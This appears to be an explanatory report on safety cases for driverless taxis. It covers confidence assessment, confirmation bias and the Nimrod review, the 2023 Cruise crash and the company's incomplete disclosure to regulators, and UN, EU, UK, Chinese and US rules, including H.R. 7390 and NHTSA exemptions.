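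The method works well as an alarm, but it deliberately gives violations extra weight, so the resulting number is not an ordinary estimate of how often the detector succeeds. Herd and colleagues tried it only in simulation, where the position of every cone is known. On a real road, a car usually cannot detect that it has missed a cone, so the monitor would need another way to check where the cones are, such as a map of the roadworks or a second sensor. The method also assumes that each group of frames is independent, although consecutive groups often show the same cones.

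There is little evidence that any of these confidence figures improve decisions. Graydon and Holloway found that the inventors of such methods usually offered an illustrative example with a plausible result instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, and reported that practitioners seriously doubt whether anyone can obtain a reliable absolute figure. In one step of that trial, the assessors assigned confidence levels of 48, 81 and 56 per cent to three sub-claims. Multiplying these gave a combined confidence of 22 per cent, while adding up the doubts gave zero. Neither result would justify deployment, but the assessors could already tell that from the three original figures.

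### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod case

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to asking engineers to argue that a system is safe. Because of confirmation bias, they will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook or explain away the rest. Leveson thinks they should try to show how the system could be unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis. Chen and colleagues cite her for a related criticism, that a notation such as GSN helps people arrange an argument but gives them little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough.

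The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft is the strongest example on her side. Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left more than 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and more than 30 per cent "unclassified", yet gave its customer the impression it had finished the work. The safety case missed the danger from the hot pipe that later ignited leaking fuel. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified this danger and could have prevented the loss.

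Independent review, the usual remedy for bias, also failed. Haddon-Cave found that the defence company QinetiQ had not done its job properly as independent adviser. Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent outside reviewers a good safeguard, but note that developers usually involve them only occasionally and mostly near the end. By then, as everyone involved knows, rejecting the case may mean cancelling a launch.

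Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want the search for defeaters to continue throughout development. They also suggest a "countercase", a complete argument that the system is not safe. The taxi company could give three engineers a month to build one, with full access to the logs and a manager who has no stake in the launch date. The main difficulty is deciding when to stop, since a determined critic can always raise another doubt. Too much caution can bloat safety cases and even get good systems rejected.

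Leveson's objection is very strong against a safety case that engineers write to justify a finished product, but weaker against one that begins with a hazard analysis and includes a serious countercase. Much of the protection then comes from the hostile analysis that Leveson recommends, and the safety case mainly ensures that someone has to respond to it.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, but hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi started to pull over while she was trapped underneath. It dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

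Pulling over after a collision is often sensible, because a car standing in a traffic lane may be hit from behind. But it assumes that the taxi has correctly detected whether it has hit a person and where that person is now. An assessor could have challenged this assumption by asking when moving would be worse than staying still. An obvious answer is when someone is under the car, and careful human drivers get out and look before they move. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the woman's legs were visible to one of the taxi's cameras throughout, so the taxi had some of the information it needed.

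Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November and changed their software so that they would stay still after a similar collision. The change reduces the risk of harm from moving after a collision but increases the risk that a stationary taxi will block an ambulance. The safety case needs evidence about both risks, including how quickly remote staff can check the scene and decide whether the taxi should move.

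Cruise met regulators on the day after the crash but did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about it before the meetings. The company tried to play the full video for regulators, but a poor internet connection interfered with the playback. The firm did not find that Cruise's staff had intended to deceive anyone. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

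California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports, and it later admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report.

No review of the argument's structure would have exposed the omission. A collision log that ended at the first stop would have looked like good evidence that the taxi brakes and stops after an impact. Assessors need direct access to recordings and staff because a company can mislead them even if every document it chooses to share is accurate.

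### Do reviewers find the flaws?

Nobody has good figures for how many flaws reviewers miss. In interviews about how they gain confidence in a safety case, 19 practitioners most often mentioned peer review, defeaters and checklists. They preferred these to numerical methods, which they did not fully trust, but a method's popularity is not evidence that it is effective. It is also unsettled whether safety cases reduce accidents, since Sujan, Habli and their colleagues found little evidence beyond case studies.

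Researchers could run a fairly simple experiment to compare review methods directly by planting 20 known flaws in a realistic case, giving it to several teams that use different methods, and counting the flaws each team finds. An assessor can also roughly estimate how many flaws a case contains without planting any. If two people review the case separately, and one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10 and six are the same, they have found 16 between them. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that the second reviewer finds about half of all the flaws. The second reviewer's 10 would then be about half of the total, so the case would contain about 20 flaws, with four still undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same flaws.

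Independent audits of driverless-vehicle developers give outsiders evidence for an argument about a developer's processes, but do not establish that a particular software release is safe enough. Edge Case Research reviewed Uber ATG's framework, and the German testing company TÜV SÜD has audited parts of Waymo's safety programme.

The value of an audit also depends on how much the auditor examined. If an auditor checks a random sample of 30 claims from a case with 1,000 and finds no flaws, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that no more than about 100 of the 1,000 are flawed. A sample of 300 with no flaws would lower that limit to about ten. Both figures assume that the auditor recognises every flaw in the sample. If auditors published the sample size, the software version and the number of defeaters left open, outsiders could judge the result without the company having to reveal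 its designs.

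## What authorities require

The law determines whether anyone outside the taxi company examines its safety case before passengers get in. In much of the world, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies its own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, investigates afterwards if something seems wrong. H.R. 7390, a bill in Congress, would make a safety case compulsory but would not require anyone to approve it.

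| Rule | What the company must show | Who checks, and when | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | No unreasonable risk; driving at least as safe as a competent and careful driver's | An approval authority, before sale | Not yet in force |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Much the same | Depends on each country's law | Adopted, but needs national rules |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No unreasonable risk compared with manual driving | An approval authority, before sale | In force |
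| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safe and legal driving, judged against official safety principles | The government, before use | Passed; full scheme planned for late 2027 |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Requirements based on the draft global regulation, with more detail | The government, before sale | Mandatory national standard |
| Current US federal law | Compliance with equipment standards | The manufacturer before sale; NHTSA afterwards | In force |
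| H.R. 7390 | No unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury | The manufacturer; NHTSA may ask for the safety case | Not law |

### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum adopted two sets of rules because its members belong to different treaties. Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. Both sets of rules require a safety case, a safety management system, monitoring in service, and tests in simulation, on a track and on the road, according to summaries by GlobalAutoRegs. UN News adds that the safety management system must cover the whole life of the driving system and be audited.

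Under No. 185, the taxi company would apply to one country's approval authority. If that authority approved the taxi, the other countries applying the regulation would have to accept the approval. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also bind authorities that receive an approval. The UK replied that they bind only the authority that grants it, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. A single team may therefore judge a safety case for dozens of countries. If one authority would accept 600 night runs on a lit track and another would ask about the nine unlit crossings, the company would have a reason to apply to the first.

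The regulation's wording allows such differences. In September 2026 the UK listed mismatches between the requirements in sections 6 and 7 and the instructions to assessors in section 8, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Some requirements have no matching assessment, and vice versa. Suppose a rule required taxis to obey a police officer's hand signals but gave assessors no way to check this. One authority might demand 200 track runs, while another accepted a paragraph in the safety case. The UK asked whether to keep section 8, align it with the requirements, simplify it, merge it into other sections or remove it. Removing it would end the mismatches, but assessors would then share even less guidance.

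A guidance document submitted to the World Forum in November 2026 explains how to provide evidence for the requirements and how to structure a safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the Forum adopts it, it should help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules in the same way. A separate workshop, which first met on 15 October, will discuss practical problems and can propose amendments.

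No authority can grant an approval under Regulation No. 185 yet. The six-month objection period that the United Nations announced in July runs until 30 January 2027. The regulation will take effect as soon as that period ends, unless too many countries object. A country that objects is not bound by it, and one that agrees can still postpone applying it.

GTR No. 26 does not bind manufacturers directly. A country that voted for it must start its own adoption process but may decide not to adopt it. The United States voted in favour, but Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a law firm's review, notes that NHTSA would still have to make its own rule, which could take years.

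### The EU, Britain and China

The EU has approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Under Regulation 2022/1426, an authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system, assesses how the design keeps people safe, and has the vehicle tested. The manufacturer must then report on safety in service. As adopted in 2022, the rules were meant for small series, which for cars means up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Member states decide where such vehicles may operate, so approval alone does not entitle the taxi company to start a service.

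Unusually, the EU regulation also gives an indicative limit for acceptable risk, of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that is one death per 200 million miles, about half the US rate. A fleet of 1,000 taxis that each run 5,000 hours a year would reach the limit with one death every two years. By the rule of three, the fleet would need six years without a death to show from driving alone that it meets the limit, so the evidence at launch has to come from other sources.

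Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a second decision to vehicle approval, in which the government uses a statement of safety principles to decide whether to authorise the vehicle as able to drive itself safely and legally. Under the Act, ministers must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, recommended that applicants submit a safety case. A named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the vehicle drives.

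The Act also makes it a crime for that company to give false safety information or withhold required information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Such a law addresses the kind of omission that followed the Cruise crash. An assessor who depends on the company's logs has more reason to trust them if the company could be prosecuted for hiding a late stop.

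China's delegate told the UN working party in January 2026 that China's national regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The session report gives no examples, so it is unclear how many of the additions are fixed tests. A company that passed fixed tests would still need a safety case for everything the tests don't cover. A manufacturer selling in both China and Europe can probably reuse much of one safety case and add evidence for the Chinese provisions.

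### Self-certification in the United States

US manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts, but not how an automated system drives. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive. The proposal keeps the limits on stopping distance, but a vehicle could meet the brake standard and still brake too late to avoid hitting someone. NHTSA called whether the vehicle brakes at the right moment "an independent question", Covington reports.

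Under this system, the company needs no federal permission to sell the taxi if it has a steering wheel and pedals. Without them, the taxi no longer meets standards written for human drivers and needs an exemption, so the same software gets a federal review in advance only in a car that lacks these controls. To grant the exemption, NHTSA generally has to find that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies and that the exemption is in the public interest. Zoox, whose robotaxi has no manual controls, applied in September 2025 for exemption from parts of eight standards and was still waiting in late June 2026.

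NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a more flexible kind of exemption. The first authorisation would cover what the vehicle can do at the time, perhaps a small, slow service in one district. NHTSA could widen it as the system improved, or change the terms if safety problems arose. This resembles a safety case whose claims are extended as evidence accumulates. But NHTSA is also rewriting the standards so that fewer vehicles without manual controls need an exemption, which would give it fewer occasions to examine a driverless vehicle before launch.

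For other vehicles, NHTSA mainly acts on crash reports. Between June 2025 and July 2026, its follow-up with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. In May 2026 it began examining the developer Avride after crashes in Texas that involved changing lanes and responding to other vehicles and to stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA can therefore enforce safety without approving vehicles in advance, but it usually does so only after a crash.

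NHTSA announced in March 2026 that it would begin work on performance requirements for automated driving. Any such standard has to be practicable and stated in objective terms, with objective tests. Such terms and tests are easy to write for a stopping distance but very hard to write for a claim such as "responds appropriately to a child". A US standard is therefore likely to be more prescriptive than the UN rules, or to cover less.

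NHTSA is replacing its 2017 guidance. It will publish draft chapters for comment and then combine them, according to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment of Automated Driving*. GlobalAutoRegs lists the safety case, safety management systems and remote assistance among the possible chapters, and gives 31 July 2027 as the closing date for comments. The guidance will be voluntary. NHTSA had just abandoned AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for driverless vehicles, partly because industry comments suggested that few companies would take part.

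### The safety case in H.R. 7390

The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), as H.R. 7390 is also known, would ban the sale of an automated driving system unless its manufacturer had developed a safety case. The case would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Its required contents include:

- the hardware and software, including sensors and redundancies
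- the operational design domain and how the system drives within it
- the hazard analyses and other engineering methods
- the system's performance, with the acceptance criteria the manufacturer used
- how the system responds to potential crashes
- how the vehicle achieves listed abilities, such as recognising when it is leaving its domain and responding to emergency vehicles
- a cybersecurity plan

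NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to issue a standard requiring a safety case for each version of the system. The manufacturer would provide the safety case on request. The deadline for the standard is only two months after comments close on NHTSA's guidance.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), a replacement text offered on 8 February, changes the main claim so that the system would have to meet "the need for motor vehicle safety". US law already defines motor vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk, so the change is smaller than it looks. More important, the text lists the safety management system, control of software changes and monitoring in service as optional contents, whereas the UN rules make the management system and monitoring compulsory. Under the American text, the taxi company could leave out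 any account of how it would discover that its taxis brake late for children on scooters.

The bill could also be hard to enforce. *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of an earlier draft by the law firm Sidley, observes that words such as "appropriately" and "sufficient" clash with the requirement for objective standards. If NHTSA rejected the taxi company's safety case because 600 runs with a dummy were too few, the company could reply that no objective rule required more. NHTSA might then check only that every required topic appears, and a well-organised but weak case would pass.

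Brooks (2026) objects more strongly in *Examining Legislative Options to Strengthen Motor Vehicle Safety, Ensure Consumer Choice*, testimony for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group. Brooks compares the safety case to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". Under the draft, merely having a safety case would also shield a company from many state and local rules.

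Part of this objection is out of date, because the bill as introduced leaves states in charge of traffic laws, insurance, vehicle registration and inspections, and keeps companies liable under common law. NHTSA can also demand the safety case at any time. The central point still holds, though, because a state could not ban the sale of a driving system whose manufacturer had developed the required safety case, even if nobody outside the company had read it. Sidley thinks states might still be able to revoke a licence for vehicles already in use, but the wording leaves this for the courts to decide.

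The bill has made little progress. A House subcommittee advanced it by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February, but Debbie Dingell, its Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted against it (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). In June the full committee still had no bipartisan agreement, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). The committee's leaders hoped to attach the bill to a large transport funding package. Farrah (2026) also favoured that route for a federal framework in *Hit the Road, Mac*, testimony for the driverless-vehicle industry.

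Another committee had approved its part of that package by 62 votes to 2 in May. That part would require makers of driverless trucks to show through a safety case that their trucks are at least as safe as trucks with human drivers. If both bills passed, a company that used the same software in a car and a truck might have to prove a different top claim for each. Wilson (2026) reports in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that the package was not yet law in mid-November, when advocacy groups were urging House Democrats to start again. Any bill not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

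### Approval in advance or enforcement afterwards

Approval in advance can catch a defect before it hurts anyone. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 taxis drives 50 million miles a year with a defect that injures one person every 2 million miles. If NHTSA takes eight months to notice the pattern and obtain a recall, the defect will injure about 17 people. Advance approval would prevent those injuries only if a test or a sceptical reader exposed the defect, and most tests would probably miss one that rare.

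Approval also takes time. If the fleet were as safe as Waymo's and replaced average human driving in the same cities, a six-month delay would lead to about 78 injury crashes that the taxis would have prevented. A new company cannot yet show that its taxis are that safe, so the authority has to weigh the possible benefit against the risk of a defect. Once the company has a long driving record, delaying a minor software update for six months would be hard to justify, especially if the update corrects a known danger.

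Supporters of self-certification can argue that it keeps responsibility with the company, which knows its vehicle best. When an authority must approve the vehicle, the company may treat safety as settled once it has a certificate, and the authority may be slow to admit a mistake. These are real weaknesses of approval, but self-certification needs a regulator that can find problems quickly and impose penalties large enough to deter companies. Cruise's penalty of $1.5 million was small for a subsidiary of General Motors.

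Granting permission in stages seems better than either extreme. The taxi company could submit its safety case, start with 50 taxis in daylight, and expand if its indicators stay within their limits. NHTSA's new exemptions already work roughly this way, but a driverless car with a steering wheel doesn't need one. Extending the approach to all driverless vehicles would require more staff at NHTSA and probably a change in the law.

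### Disclosure and trade secrets

Publishing every safety case in full could expose sensitive information. A competitor could copy the design of a detector, and an attacker could use a list of conditions that blind it. Full publication could also make safety cases less candid, because companies may list fewer defeaters if they fear the list will be used against them in court.

None of this is a good reason to keep the case from the authority. Regulators routinely handle confidential designs, and H.R. 7390 refers to procedures for protecting them. If NHTSA has to ask for a safety case, it will probably ask mostly after crashes, when the case is least useful for prevention. NHTSA could require every company to submit its case before launch with little loss of secrecy, even if it had time to examine only some of them.

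The public needs less detail. The taxi company could publish its acceptance criteria, its software version and the speed at which its taxis pass parked vans. It could also report that the taxis braked in time in all 600 night runs, and that it has not yet tested the nine unlit crossings. A competitor would learn almost nothing about the detector, but a parent or a city engineer could ask why the taxis use those crossings at all. Brooks complains that manufacturers can black out large parts of their crash reports without a reasonable claim of confidentiality, so any duty to publish would have to list what a company may not withhold.

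Secrecy between companies can also weaken a safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency have examined whether authorities should approve a driving system separately from the vehicle. A supplier could then sell one approved system to several carmakers without repeating every assessment. According to the paper, however, companies might withhold information from one another, and legal responsibility could become unclear. If the supplier tested its system only on tyres with 3 millimetres of tread and did not tell the carmaker, the carmaker's safety case would depend on a tread depth that nobody maintains.

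In September 2026 the UN working party set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios, according to GlobalAutoRegs. For example, if one company reports that its software mistook a child on a scooter for a cyclist, others can test for the same error before their own vehicles encounter such a child, and the first company does not have to reveal how its detector works.
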